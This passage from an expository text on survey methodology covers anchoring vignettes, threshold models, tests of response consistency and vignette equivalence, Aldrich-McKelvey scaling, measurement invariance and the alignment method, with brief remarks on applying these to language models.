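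### An eye chart in China and Slovakia

King and colleagues also tested the model on eyesight, which an eye test can measure directly. They used World Health Organization surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Interviewers asked respondents how much difficulty they had had in the past 30 days recognising someone they knew across a road, about 20 metres away. The five answers ranged from "none" to "extreme/cannot do". A random half of the respondents also rated eight vignettes. One described Angela, who needs glasses to read newsprint but can easily recognise faces from 10 metres.

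A random half of the respondents took an eye test with the Snellen chart, on which they had to say which way rows of ever smaller Es were facing. The score is the distance at which a person with normal sight would see as well as the respondent does at 6 metres, so a higher score means worse sight. The other two measures also run from good sight to bad:

| | Eye chart (metres) | Ordered probit | Threshold model |
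|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 8.006 | 0.660 | 0.286 |
| China | 10.780 | 0.673 | 0.749 |
| Difference (standard error) | −2.774 (0.452) | −0.013 (0.053) | −0.463 (0.053) |

Chinese respondents did clearly worse than Slovaks on the eye chart, which the researchers attributed to poorer health care and a shortage of glasses. Ordered probit found no difference between the countries, but the threshold model found a substantial one in the same direction as the chart. Slovaks held their own eyesight to a higher standard, so they reported difficulties that Chinese respondents with the same eyesight would not have mentioned.

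This is better evidence than the comparison of China and Mexico, but it confirms only the direction of the correction. The chart gives metres and the model gives standard deviations, so the table cannot show whether the correction was too small or too large. The evidence also comes from a single pair of countries, and a correction no better than chance would have got the direction right half the time. Finally, recognising a face across a road is about as concrete as survey questions get, so readers in two countries are more likely to agree about Angela's eyesight than about how much say Toshiro has in government.

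### How many vignettes, and where on the scale

One vignette is enough to estimate the model, and King and colleagues think one would have shown the direction of the difference between China and Mexico. They recommend using more because a single vignette may be badly written. In their experience, the first two or three provide most of the benefit if they are close to the respondents' own levels.

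A vignette works best when it lies between the thresholds of the groups being compared. For example, the first threshold for the women in the table above is 0.55 in Mexico and −0.51 in China. Suppose a new vignette described someone at 0.02, halfway between the two. Given the estimated random error, about three-quarters of these women in Mexico would say that this person has no say at all, compared with about a quarter in China. The researcher could use this large difference to estimate how far apart the thresholds are. If the person were at 3 instead, almost nobody in either country would choose "no say at all", so the ratings would contain almost no information about the first threshold.

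The five original vignettes lie between 0.62 and 1.28, so they are most informative about the two lowest thresholds in Mexico and the two highest in China. King and colleagues would add new vignettes at the extremes of the scale. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends spreading vignettes evenly over the range of the self-assessments and, if possible, having one just above and one just below each respondent's answer.

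Adding vignettes lengthens the interview. As Greene and colleagues point out, it also makes the estimates firmer but raises the chance that at least one vignette violates the assumptions. A pretest can help the researcher decide how many to use. The researcher gives all the vignettes to everyone, leaves out different subsets in the analysis, and checks whether the threshold coefficients stay about the same.

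### What the simulations test

King and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 2,000 respondents who assessed themselves and 2,000 who rated three vignettes. Both the actual levels and all the thresholds were one unit higher in one of two simulated countries than in the other. Because levels and thresholds shifted together, the self-assessments alone did not show the difference, and ordered probit found none. The threshold model recovered the true difference of 1 with an average error of 0.003, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameter values in 94% to 97% of the data sets.

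These results show that the estimation procedure works when the model is true. The researchers generated the data from the model, with normal errors, the right variables and both assumptions satisfied, and they say that the simulations do not show how the procedure performs when these conditions don't hold. In *Anchoring vignettes and self-assessed ratings*, Rice (2014) set out to address this with simulations in which the two assumptions fail to varying degrees.

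The effect of a simple kind of failure follows directly from the equations. If only the Chinese respondents judge themselves more harshly than the people in the vignettes, by the same amount d at every threshold, the model places them too low by d. A failure of 0.364 would produce the whole estimated difference between the countries. That is about a third of the estimated gap in the first threshold, so even a moderate failure could matter.

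### Choosing between the model and the recode

The recode needs only response consistency and vignette equivalence. The threshold model also needs the level to depend on X in the way the researcher has specified, the errors to be normal, and V to account for every link between a person's self-assessment and the same person's vignette ratings. The last requirement is hard to meet because some people are reluctant to call any problem severe, whether their own or someone else's, and their age, sex and schooling may not reveal this reluctance.

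van Soest and Voňková (2012), in *Testing Parametric Models Using Anchoring Vignettes against Nonparametric Alternatives*, checked the model against the recode. They used self-assessments and three vignettes for each of six areas of health, from about 4,370 people aged 50 and over in eight European countries. They calculated how many respondents should fall at each position relative to the vignettes if the model were correct, and compared this with the actual numbers. The standard model failed in all six areas.

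They then tested an extension that moves all of a respondent's thresholds up or down together, by an amount specific to that person. It did better, especially for pain and for concentration and memory, but it also failed in every area of health when they compared southern with northern Europe.

Even so, the errors were small. In the south, 83.8% of respondents rated their breathing problems as milder than those in any vignette, against 63.8% in the north. The extended model predicted 83.0% and 65.9%. The model's errors did not change the conclusion about which region was healthier in any of the six areas. With thousands of respondents, a statistical test can reject a model whose errors are too small to affect a ranking.

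The recode is safer for comparing a few groups when everyone has rated the vignettes, as long as ties do not leave too many respondents with wide ranges. The model is better when only a subsample has rated the vignettes or when the researcher wants to control for several characteristics at once. It can also estimate things that the recode cannot, such as how Chinese respondents would have described their influence if they had used Mexican thresholds. A researcher who plans to use the model can still have everyone in the pretest rate every vignette, then check whether the model reproduces the recoded answers.

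## Checking whether the vignettes can be trusted

The recode and the threshold model both produce corrected answers even if response consistency or vignette equivalence fails, so researchers have to test the two assumptions separately, but often they have not. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, point out that nobody had formally evaluated many of the vignettes already in use around the world. Most existing tests concern health, because researchers can check answers about health against measurements or detailed questions about what people can do.

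### Rating a description of oneself

The most direct test of response consistency is to show respondents a vignette that describes them, without telling them so. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues did this with about 1,610 members of an American internet panel in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011). Voňková, a co-author, gives the full results in her thesis, *The Use of Subjective Survey Data* (2011).

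In December 2008 the respondents rated their difficulties in several areas of health, from "none" to "extreme", and answered detailed questions about each area. For sleep, the questions covered how long they took to fall asleep, how often they woke in the night and how rested they felt in the morning. In March 2009 the researchers turned each person's answers into vignettes about someone else, such as John, who usually needs half an hour or more to fall asleep. They added two other vignettes in each area so that respondents would be unlikely to recognise themselves. A respondent who judges John by the standard she used for herself should give him the same rating, apart from random error.

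| | "None" for oneself | "None" for the vignette | Correlation between self-assessment and vignette rating | Correlation between the 2008 and 2009 self-assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 25.0% | 26.6% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Mobility | 57.5% | 58.6% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Low mood | 39.5% | 44.8% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Breathing | 69.5% | 50.0% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Concentration and memory | 41.2% | 30.2% | 0.33 | 0.61 |

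For sleep, the vignette ratings matched the original self-assessments as closely as the respondents' own second self-assessments did, and statistical tests found no systematic difference. The tests did find a systematic difference in the other four areas. For mobility, it disappeared among respondents who happened to see their own vignette before the other two, but differences are harder to detect in this smaller group.

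Kapteyn and colleagues suspect that the problem lies more with the descriptions than with the respondents. The memory vignette combined six answers, such as how many of five new names the person would remember the next day. It may have left out much of what people mean by trouble concentrating, and some respondents may have skimmed it because it was long. Random error could also produce part of the pattern. Most respondents were healthy, so mistakes in describing or rating them mainly make them look less healthy. Voňková calculated that if the vignettes were simply noisier than the self-assessments, the ratings would shift in the observed direction, though typically by less than they did.

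The researchers also fitted a threshold model to both sets of ratings. In all five areas, the data were consistent with the gaps between thresholds being the same for self-ratings and vignette ratings. This is weaker support than equal thresholds would be, because a woman who is stricter with herself than with John by the same amount at every threshold would have the same gaps for both.

In another respect, the experiment's test is stricter than a comparison between countries requires. If people everywhere are equally strict with themselves, the correction shifts every country's result by the same amount, and the differences between countries remain. To find out whether this strictness varies by country, researchers would have to run the experiment in several countries and compare the size of the mismatch.

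### Comparing corrected answers with measurements

Another way to test response consistency is to see whether the correction brings self-assessments closer to an independent measure, as it did with the eye chart in China and Slovakia. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007), in *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*, tried this in an online survey completed by about 3,500 students at University College Dublin. Students reported how many drinks they had on a typical day when they drank, and described their drinking on a scale from "mild" to "extreme". They then rated invented students who had a stated number of drinks on a night out.

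Students who had 7 to 9 drinks judged others about as leniently as themselves. Of this group, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of someone who had 7 to 10 drinks. Among all students, 38.7% judged that person's drinking excessive or extreme. The two ratings differed more among students who had ten or more drinks. Of these, 47.8% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, but only 39.9% said the same of a similar drinker.

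After correcting for thresholds, the correlation between the students' underlying assessment of their drinking and the amount they reported drinking rose from 0.636 to 0.734. The correction also widened the gap between Irish and foreign students, because foreign students often called drinking moderate when Irish students called it mild.

A strict statistical test still rejected the model that assumes response consistency and that both measures reflect exactly the same quantity. Van Soest and colleagues attribute this to the second assumption, since the number of drinks on an occasion leaves out how often someone drinks. That explanation is reasonable, but drinking is also an unusually favourable case, because the vignettes stated a number of drinks, the same quantity the supposedly objective question measured.

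Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, got worse results with older people in England, using many measurements instead of one. They tested memory and concentration in 1,782 people with nine tests, including word recall and mental arithmetic. For mobility, they gave 1,280 people a timed eight-foot walk and asked about specific tasks, such as climbing a flight of stairs.

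Suppose two groups do equally well on all the tests, but one reports more difficulty. If the tests capture everything relevant, the groups must have different thresholds for judging themselves. The vignette ratings give a second estimate of these thresholds, and the two estimates should agree if response consistency holds. They did not agree for mobility or for memory and concentration. When the researchers compared only the gaps between thresholds, the estimates were consistent for memory and concentration but not for mobility.

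A defender of the method can reply that the tests missed something, since people with poor balance may walk eight feet at a normal speed and still be right to report more trouble moving around. A large set of tests makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the working-paper version, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2009) say the results cast some doubt on the method, at least for these two areas of health.

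Evidence from comparisons between countries is mixed, and *Anchoring Vignettes and Cross-country Comparability* calls the evidence on the two assumptions "equivocal". Voňková describes a study in which vignettes helped explain why more people in the Netherlands than in the United States report a health problem that limits their work, although the Dutch have less diabetes, heart disease and other illness. The vignettes showed that Americans apply a tougher standard before calling someone disabled, which accounts for a substantial part of the difference. In another study she describes, using nine vignettes did not bring reports of work disability any closer to grip strength, but this result is hard to interpret because grip strength is a crude measure of whether someone can work.

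Her own results are more informative, because they show that the outcome can depend on which vignette researchers choose. Using a European survey of people aged 50 and over, she corrected the self-assessments with one vignette at a time. She then checked how closely the levels predicted from people's country, age, schooling and other characteristics matched the predicted scores on objective tests. For memory in 2004, the correlation with a delayed word-recall test was:

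| Correction | Correlation with word recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Vignette with the mildest problems | 0.52 |
| Vignette with moderate problems | 0.74 |
| Vignette with the most severe problems | 0.83 |

The next round of the survey kept only one vignette in each area, and for memory it was the mildest. Correcting with that vignette lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.43. The vignettes kept for the other two areas raised the correlation, from 0.45 to 0.53 for breathing and from 0.55 to 0.63 for mobility.

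The method's developers expect an imperfect correction to usually be better than none, but the memory results are a clear exception. A researcher with only the mildest vignette and no recall test could not have known that the correction made things worse.

### Whether everyone sees the same person

Researchers usually check vignette equivalence by counting how many respondents put the vignettes in the intended order. In *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, Grol-Prokopczyk (2014) gave 1,765 Americans four vignettes about health and three about political efficacy. With ties counted as correct, 89% of respondents kept to the intended order for health and 79% for political efficacy, even though the political set had fewer vignettes to put in order.

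Almost three-quarters of the political reversals involved the same two characters. One is worried about speeding cars but has given up hope of help and contacts nobody. The other writes to a local official and gets a form letter. The researcher had placed the letter writer higher, but Grol-Prokopczyk suggests that some readers find a form letter more insulting than silence. Careless mistakes would be spread across all the pairs, so this concentration suggests that the wording caused the reversals.

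Agreement on the order is a weak test, because two groups can rank the same people identically and still disagree about how far apart they are. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore test the distances. They take one vignette as a reference and let the perceived level of each of the others vary with a characteristic X, such as education:

Z₁ = θ₁ + random error

Zⱼ = θⱼ + δⱼX + random error, for every other vignette j

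If everyone sees the same level in each vignette, every δⱼ is zero. In two of the mobility vignettes, Robert walks 200 metres without trouble but tires after a kilometre, and Tom's swollen legs make it an effort to walk around his home. If educated readers see a larger difference between Robert and Tom than other readers do, the two groups must disagree about at least one man's mobility. The data from England contradicted vignette equivalence in this way for both mobility and memory.

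The test cannot detect when readers in one country see more mobility in every vignette by the same amount, because the distances between the vignettes do not change. The ratings look exactly as they would if those readers had different thresholds, so the correction wrongly treats the difference as one of thresholds. Only evidence from outside the ratings, such as measurements or interviews about how people understood the stories, can reveal the problem.

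*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, for mobility as well as for memory and concentration. Within single countries, vignette equivalence held in most of the African countries but not in Tanzania, and failed in most of the Asian countries but not in India. Vignettes that work within one country may therefore not work for comparisons between countries, though these results don't show how far off the corrected rankings were.

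### The age and sex of invented people

Many surveys try to encourage response consistency by asking respondents to imagine that the people in the vignettes are their own age, and by matching the names in the vignettes to the respondent's gender. Grol-Prokopczyk tested both practices.

In two earlier surveys, older respondents had rated the people in the vignettes more harshly than younger respondents did, so after the correction, health appeared not to decline with age. Older respondents had probably overlooked the instruction and judged the invented people by the standard of someone younger. In the new experiment, half the respondents read each person's age in the vignette, and half read only a short introduction about "people your age". The ratings did not differ between the two versions, and neither produced the implausible age pattern. Shorter instructions and a switch from telephone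 to internet may have helped, so the experiment does not prove that either wording solved the problem. Grol-Prokopczyk recommends stating the age in the vignette, since tired respondents may ignore an introduction.

Respondents also read vignettes with randomly assigned male or female names. They rated men as slightly less healthy than women with identical descriptions, but most of the difference came from one vignette that mentioned minor headaches. Headaches are more common in women, so readers may have taken them as a worse sign in a man. Van Soest and colleagues also found that students in Dublin judged the same number of drinks more excessive when the drinker had a woman's name.

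The two assumptions conflict here. Changing a name to match the respondent may make the person easier to identify with, which helps response consistency. But if readers see a different level of health in John than in Jennifer, men and women are no longer rating the same vignette. Surveys that change names to suit each country run the same risk, and the risk grows with every other detail they adapt.

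Adding detail creates a similar difficulty. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, found that precise descriptions help readers understand a vignette in the same way but can make the person described seem unlike them. Patients may then judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves. Interviews with a small group had suggested that the vignettes mostly met both requirements, but in the main study the researchers came to doubt the vignettes' reliability. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested pictures as an alternative to long texts.

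### Political attitudes and school questionnaires

Vignettes have to concern the same subject as the question they correct, because people don't use rating scales the same way on every topic. In Grol-Prokopczyk's survey, Black respondents rated the health vignettes lower than white respondents did (−0.423 in the regression) but rated the political ones higher (+0.397). Using the health vignettes to correct political answers would therefore have adjusted those answers in the wrong direction.

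People also use response categories differently within a culturally uniform population. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes on economic well-being and political efficacy in three national surveys of Qatari citizens between 2013 and 2015. Category use varied with age, sex, social class and education, and ignoring this led to misleading conclusions. Because the surveys covered only one country, they cannot show whether a correction changes country rankings. The comparison of China and Mexico remains the clearest political example of a correction that reversed the order of two countries.

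*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) found in experiments that individual differences in scale use had little to do with people's observed characteristics. This doesn't contradict the Qatari result, because the experiments tested whether people treat the steps on a scale as equal in size, while the Qatari vignettes measured where each category begins. Two people can both use equal steps and still start calling an economy "good" at different points.

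Michael Bratton used vignettes to study democracy in Africa in 2010. With a concept this broad, the main worry is vignette equivalence. For example, a vignette might describe a country with free elections and widespread hunger. A reader who thinks of democracy as a way of choosing governments may rate the country high, while one who expects democracy to provide for basic needs may rate it low. The threshold model would treat this as a difference in how strictly they use the scale, even though they disagree about what democracy is.

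PISA, the international study of 15-year-old students, has included vignettes in its student questionnaires, and researchers have disputed whether they made the answers more valid. The question is hard to settle partly because corrected answers can look better for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose students answer two unrelated questions and rate a vignette, all at random. Call the answers x₁ and x₂ and the rating z, and let all three have the same variance. The raw answers are uncorrelated, but the corrected answers x₁ − z and x₂ − z have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain z. The recode has a similar effect, since a student who rates the vignettes low gets high codes on every question.

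Higher correlations between corrected answers are therefore poor evidence that a correction worked, and so are higher correlations with test scores. If good readers rate the vignettes differently from poor readers, the corrected answers will correlate with reading ability even when the original answers contain no information. A fairer test would check whether the corrected answers predict an outcome better than the vignette ratings alone do.

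### Writing a vignette for a value

Values are even harder to check because they have no objective test like an eye chart. Researchers could compare reported religiosity with attendance at services, but attendance is weaker evidence of religiosity where everyone goes than where hardly anyone does. They could still ask people about their religious practices and later show them a vignette built from their answers, as Kapteyn and colleagues did for health. The memory results suggest this would work badly if the answers left out much of what people mean by being religious.

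Response consistency is also more doubtful here. Bago d'Uva and colleagues note that people who are out of work may understate their own health to justify not working, but have no such reason to understate the health of someone in a vignette. Similarly, people who are expected to be devout may exaggerate their own faith but rate an invented person's frankly. The Dublin students' answers show that the comparison can still work on a sensitive subject, but their survey was anonymous and password-protected, and excessive drinking may carry less shame at university than unbelief does in a religious town.

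The developers recommend describing concrete behaviour, but readers in different countries can still interpret the same description differently. Grol-Prokopczyk gives the example of an obese person, who may look healthy in a poor country, where weight shows that someone has enough to eat, and unhealthy in a rich one. Similarly, if a vignette describes a woman who prays once a day and asks how important religion is in her life, readers in a very religious country may say "a little", and readers in a secular one "a lot".

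If both groups picture the same strength of belief, their thresholds differ and the vignette works as intended. But readers in the secular country may infer that she believes more strongly, because she prays although few people around her do. They may be right about how such a woman would feel in their own country. In that case, the two groups have pictured different people, and correcting for the difference would introduce an error. Calling her "devout" would not help, because each reader would still have to decide how much belief that word implies.

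The problem is smaller where a value can be described as a set of opinions about particular cases. Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The vignettes could be:

1. Rosa thinks that a woman should stay married even if her husband beats her.
2. Maria thinks that a woman may divorce a husband who beats her, but not one she has merely stopped loving.
3. Ana thinks that anyone may end a marriage for any reason.

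Respondents would say how justifiable each woman thinks divorce is, and then answer for themselves. They would not have to guess at anyone's motives, because the text states which divorces each woman accepts. They could still interpret the same view differently, since Maria's may look bold where divorced women lose their homes and children, and cautious where they don't. The corrected answers would also measure only the acceptance of divorce on these grounds, not, for example, whether the respondent thinks the law should make divorce easy.

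Such a set still needs a pretest in every country and language. The distances between the ratings of Rosa, Maria and Ana should be about the same everywhere. Interviewers should also ask some respondents to explain their ratings, because a shift that affects all three women equally would not change those distances.

### Signs of failure

A set of vignettes has probably failed, or needs rewriting, if:

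- many respondents reverse the same two vignettes, or one group reverses them much more often than another
- groups differ in how far apart they place two vignettes
- the ranking of countries changes depending on which vignette the researcher uses for the correction
- ratings change with a name, a sex or another detail that should make no difference
- people rate a disguised description of themselves differently from themselves, by an amount that varies between countries
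- the corrected answers fit measurements or well-established facts less well than the raw answers did.

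## Other ways to find and correct unequal scales

Most national surveys have never included vignettes, so political scientists who use their data look for a common standard elsewhere in the questionnaire. They may use political parties that every respondent has placed on a scale, or compare answers to several questions about the same value to find questions that work differently in some countries. Researchers could apply all these methods to language models, but most of the methods need many respondents who differ from one another, which a single model does not readily provide.

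### Parties as anchors

Election surveys often ask people to place the main parties on a scale from left to right, and then themselves. Aldrich and McKelvey's *A Method of Scaling* (1977), on which King and colleagues drew for their vignettes, treats parties and candidates as fixed points. Each has one true position, which everyone perceives with some random error, and each respondent then distorts the whole scale in a personal way:

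zᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢθⱼ + error

Here zᵢⱼ is where respondent i places party j, and θⱼ is the party's true position. The shift aᵢ (to the left or right) and the stretch bᵢ work as in the simplified vignette model. If they also apply to the respondent's self-placement yᵢ, the corrected position is (yᵢ − aᵢ)/bᵢ.

Lo, Proksch and Gschwend (2014), in *A Common Left-Right Scale for Voters and Parties in Europe*, give an example with two British voters and a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that both voters place themselves at 4, and that the true positions of the parties are −1 (Labour), 0 (Liberal Democrats) and 1 (Conservatives). The best-fitting shifts and stretches are then:

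| | Labour | Liberal Democrats | Conservatives | Self | Shift | Stretch | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Second voter | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −0.20 |

The two voters gave the same answer about themselves, but the first is close to the Conservatives and the second is slightly to the left of the Liberal Democrats.

In a real survey, the researcher also has to estimate the parties' positions. The 1977 procedure chooses the positions that leave the smallest errors after fitting the best shift and stretch for each respondent. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (Swatton, 2023) shows that this requires at least three parties. With only two, some shift and stretch will fit any pair of ratings perfectly, so the ratings can't be used to estimate where the parties stand, although the usual software still reports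 positions.

The method relies on the same two assumptions as vignettes, but the assumption that everyone sees the same thing is less safe with real parties, because people have feelings about them. *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) found that in 2012 American liberals tended to place everyone too far to the right, and conservatives too far to the left. Each side put itself near the middle of the scale and its opponents near the end. The correction moved the two sides further apart, and Hare and colleagues conclude that self-placements understate how polarised American voters are. But a conservative who places the Democrats on the far left may really believe that they are extreme. The equation cannot separate that belief from the conservative's way of using the scale, so the correction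 may remove some of both.

The original procedure also drops anyone who left even one party unplaced, and it gives no margin of error for a respondent's own position. Hare and colleagues solve both problems with a Bayesian version. Their prior distributions treat any shift or stretch between −100 and 100 as equally likely. To fix the direction and unit of the scale, they hold one liberal figure close to −1 and one conservative figure close to 1. A simulation then draws thousands of sets of values for all the unknowns, favouring those that fit the answers well. Each set includes a corrected position for every respondent, and the spread of a respondent's positions across the sets shows how uncertain the estimate is. The simulation treats missing placements as unknowns too, although Hare and colleagues still require at least three placements from each respondent.

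Swatton points out that the equations in the two versions run in opposite directions. The 1977 version calculates the true position from the reported one, so the second voter's stretch of 5 would be 0.2 in that version. Researchers comparing published estimates need to check which version produced them.

### When countries have no parties in common

Aldrich-McKelvey scaling makes people within a country comparable, but it does not link countries whose voters rated different parties. Lo and colleagues faced this problem with the 2009 European Election Study, which covered 162 parties. The procedure sets the average party position in every country to zero. If all the parties in one country were half a unit further right than those in another, the estimates would not show the difference.

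They linked the countries through the European Parliament, where national parties join groups with parties from other countries. If parties choose their group mainly by its position on the left-right scale, the groups give the countries shared reference points. This is sensible for Europe, but nothing similar connects China with Mexico. Researchers can also invent parties to serve as shared reference points. According to Hare and colleagues, Bakker, Jolly, Polk and Poole asked experts across Europe to place fictional parties with made-up programmes on a left-right scale, which amounts to using vignettes.

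Missing anchors would be less of a problem with a language model, because the researcher can ask it about Swedish or Mexican parties in any language. The method also doesn't need a large population, since every set of placements has its own shift and stretch. A researcher could treat each language condition as a respondent, have the model place several parties and itself, and compare the corrected positions.

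But the model may have learned different things about a party from texts in different languages. If Chinese texts describe the two main American parties as nearly alike and English texts describe them as far apart, the model's placements will differ because of what it has read, and the correction will treat this as a difference in scale use. Parties also don't help much with questions such as how important religion is in one's life.

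### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

When a survey has several questions about the same value, researchers can compare how the answers go together in each country. Multi-group factor analysis assumes that one unobserved level, ξ, affects the answers to all of them. The answer to question k is

xₖ = νₖ + λₖξ + error,

an equation that Sühr and colleagues also use to explain why personality tests may not carry over to language models. The intercept νₖ is the expected answer of someone whose level is zero. The loading λₖ is the amount by which the answer rises when the level rises by one unit.

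The researcher estimates intercepts and loadings for each country and tests whether they are equal. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, an introduction for political scientists, distinguishes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What the countries must share | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the value, with clear loadings in the same direction | The structure of the concept, but no scores |
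| Metric | Equal loadings as well | How much people within each country differ, and how the value varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Equal intercepts as well | Country averages |

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are, and every loading is 1 in countries A and B. Each intercept is also the same in both countries, except the one for divorce, which is 5 in A and 6 in B. Metric invariance holds, so if young people are one unit more permissive than old people, their answers are one point higher in both countries. But scalar invariance fails, because equally permissive people rate divorce one point higher in B than in A.

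The test can detect this only because the other two questions don't show the same difference. If all three intercepts were one point higher in B, the data would pass the test for scalar invariance, and people in B would appear more permissive. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out a general habit of choosing higher categories.

A failed test is also hard to interpret when there are many countries. Researchers usually check how much worse the model fits when they force the parameters to be equal. One common rule rejects metric invariance if a measure called the comparative fit index falls by more than 0.01 and two other measures agree, but this rule comes from simulations with two groups. With 60 countries, there are 1,770 pairs to compare for every loading and intercept. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that more pairs mean a greater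 chance of a false alarm. A traditional fallback is partial invariance, which allows the comparison if at least half of the questions have equal parameters.

### The alignment method

*IRT studies of many groups* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2014) describes another solution, the alignment method, which estimates country averages without requiring exact invariance. The method first estimates all the loadings and intercepts freely, with every country's average set to zero, so any real difference between the averages appears in the intercepts. It then adjusts the averages and variances to make most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across countries, even if this leaves a few that differ a lot.

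Suppose all loadings are 1 and B's intercepts on three questions are higher than A's by 1, 1 and 3 points. People in B may be one unit higher on the value, with two points of bias on the third question, or 1.67 units higher, with some bias on all three. The alignment method selects the first explanation because it leaves two questions unbiased. This is reasonable if most questions work well. But if the first two questions share a translation error and the third is sound, the true difference is 3 units and the method estimates 1.

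Muthén, Asparouhov and others have suggested that the averages remain reliable when up to 20%, 25% or 29% of the parameters differ between countries. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* tested the method on data well outside these limits. In the World Values Survey, 89,565 people in 60 countries rated how essential free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women are to democracy. The intercepts deviated in 37% to 55% of the countries, depending on the question. Even so, in data simulated from the estimated parameters, the method recovered the country averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98.

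The study concludes from this that the averages are approximately comparable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the simulation assumed that the estimated parameters were correct. It shows that the method would find the right averages if its explanation of the intercepts were true, but it doesn't test that explanation. The choice of method also changed some countries' ranks considerably, even though the aligned averages correlated strongly with the simple ones.

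### The dispute over emancipative values

The sharpest disagreement about these tests concerns the index of emancipative values, which Christian Welzel developed from Ronald Inglehart's work with the World Values Survey. Its twelve questions cover personal autonomy, gender equality, the people's voice in decisions, and "choice", meaning acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested it across ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was negative or close to zero, so the index failed even configural invariance. Sokolov also used a more lenient Bayesian test, which allows small differences in parameters. Only the questions about choice passed it, and they passed across all the countries in the survey.

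Alemán and Woods had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about several of the survey's value scales, including the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. Sokolov quotes them as saying that the scales are mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". He objects that they used only eleven of the twelve questions about emancipative values and tested only four of the ten zones, three of them represented by a single country each. But his own wider test supports their conclusion about the emancipative values index. Studies of other questionnaires have found more comparability. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites two that found metric invariance for the short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire in the European Social Survey, which would justify comparing relationships between variables across countries, but not average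 scores.

Welzel and Inglehart reject this standard. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that researchers should judge an index mainly by how well it predicts other variables, rather than by how closely the answers to its questions correlate. They consider their index formative, meaning that the questions define the value instead of reflecting a single underlying trait. An index of living standards, for instance, can add up housing, diet and schooling whether or not the same people have all three. They also say that the index describes societies rather than individuals, and that its parts correlate far more strongly between countries than between people because averaging removes individual errors.

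But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If people throughout a country tend to choose high categories, all of its averages rise together, which can make the averages correlate across countries. Sokolov attributes part of the strong correlations to such errors.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued in *Non-Invariance?* that much non-invariance is a mathematical result of answer scales having ends. When a country's average is close to one end, its answers have little room to vary. For example, if everyone who says yes to the harder of two yes-or-no questions also says yes to the easier one, the correlation between the answers is 1 in a country where half the people say yes to each. In a country where half say yes to one and 95% to the other, it cannot exceed 0.23. The loadings will differ between these countries even if everyone understands the questions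 the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that non-invariance made no difference to how such indices relate to other variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. They point out that checking an index against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer and colleagues agree that factor analysis can mislead when the data break its assumptions. But they use simulations and the survey's own questions about choice to show that expected correlations can contain bias. Welzel's side answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that non-invariance follows from differences in averages on scales with fixed ends.

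The arithmetic argument is right that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. Factor models for ordered categories reduce the problem by placing thresholds on an unbounded underlying quantity. But the argument is not a positive reason to trust the averages, and correlations with other variables are weak evidence for them. In Sen's comparison of Bihar, Kerala and the United States, reported illness rises with wealth and schooling. Someone who believed that prosperity makes people ill would find the correlation they expected, although different thresholds for reporting illness probably explain much of it. Researchers who use these surveys to judge language models face the same uncertainty.

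### Testing one question at a time

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can show which particular questions work differently. In its simplest form, the probability that a respondent answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(b − μ)),

where μ is the respondent's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. In a survey of values, μ would be the respondent's level of the value, and b the level at which half of respondents agree with the statement.

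To test for differential item functioning (DIF), the researcher estimates b in two groups and compares the results. But the answers depend only on b − μ. As with levels and thresholds, the researcher therefore needs a common standard, in this case a set of anchor questions without DIF. This is circular, because the test is meant to identify those questions. Researchers often start by using every question as an anchor, remove those that appear to have DIF, and repeat the test. This works if the faulty questions are a minority or if their errors cancel out.

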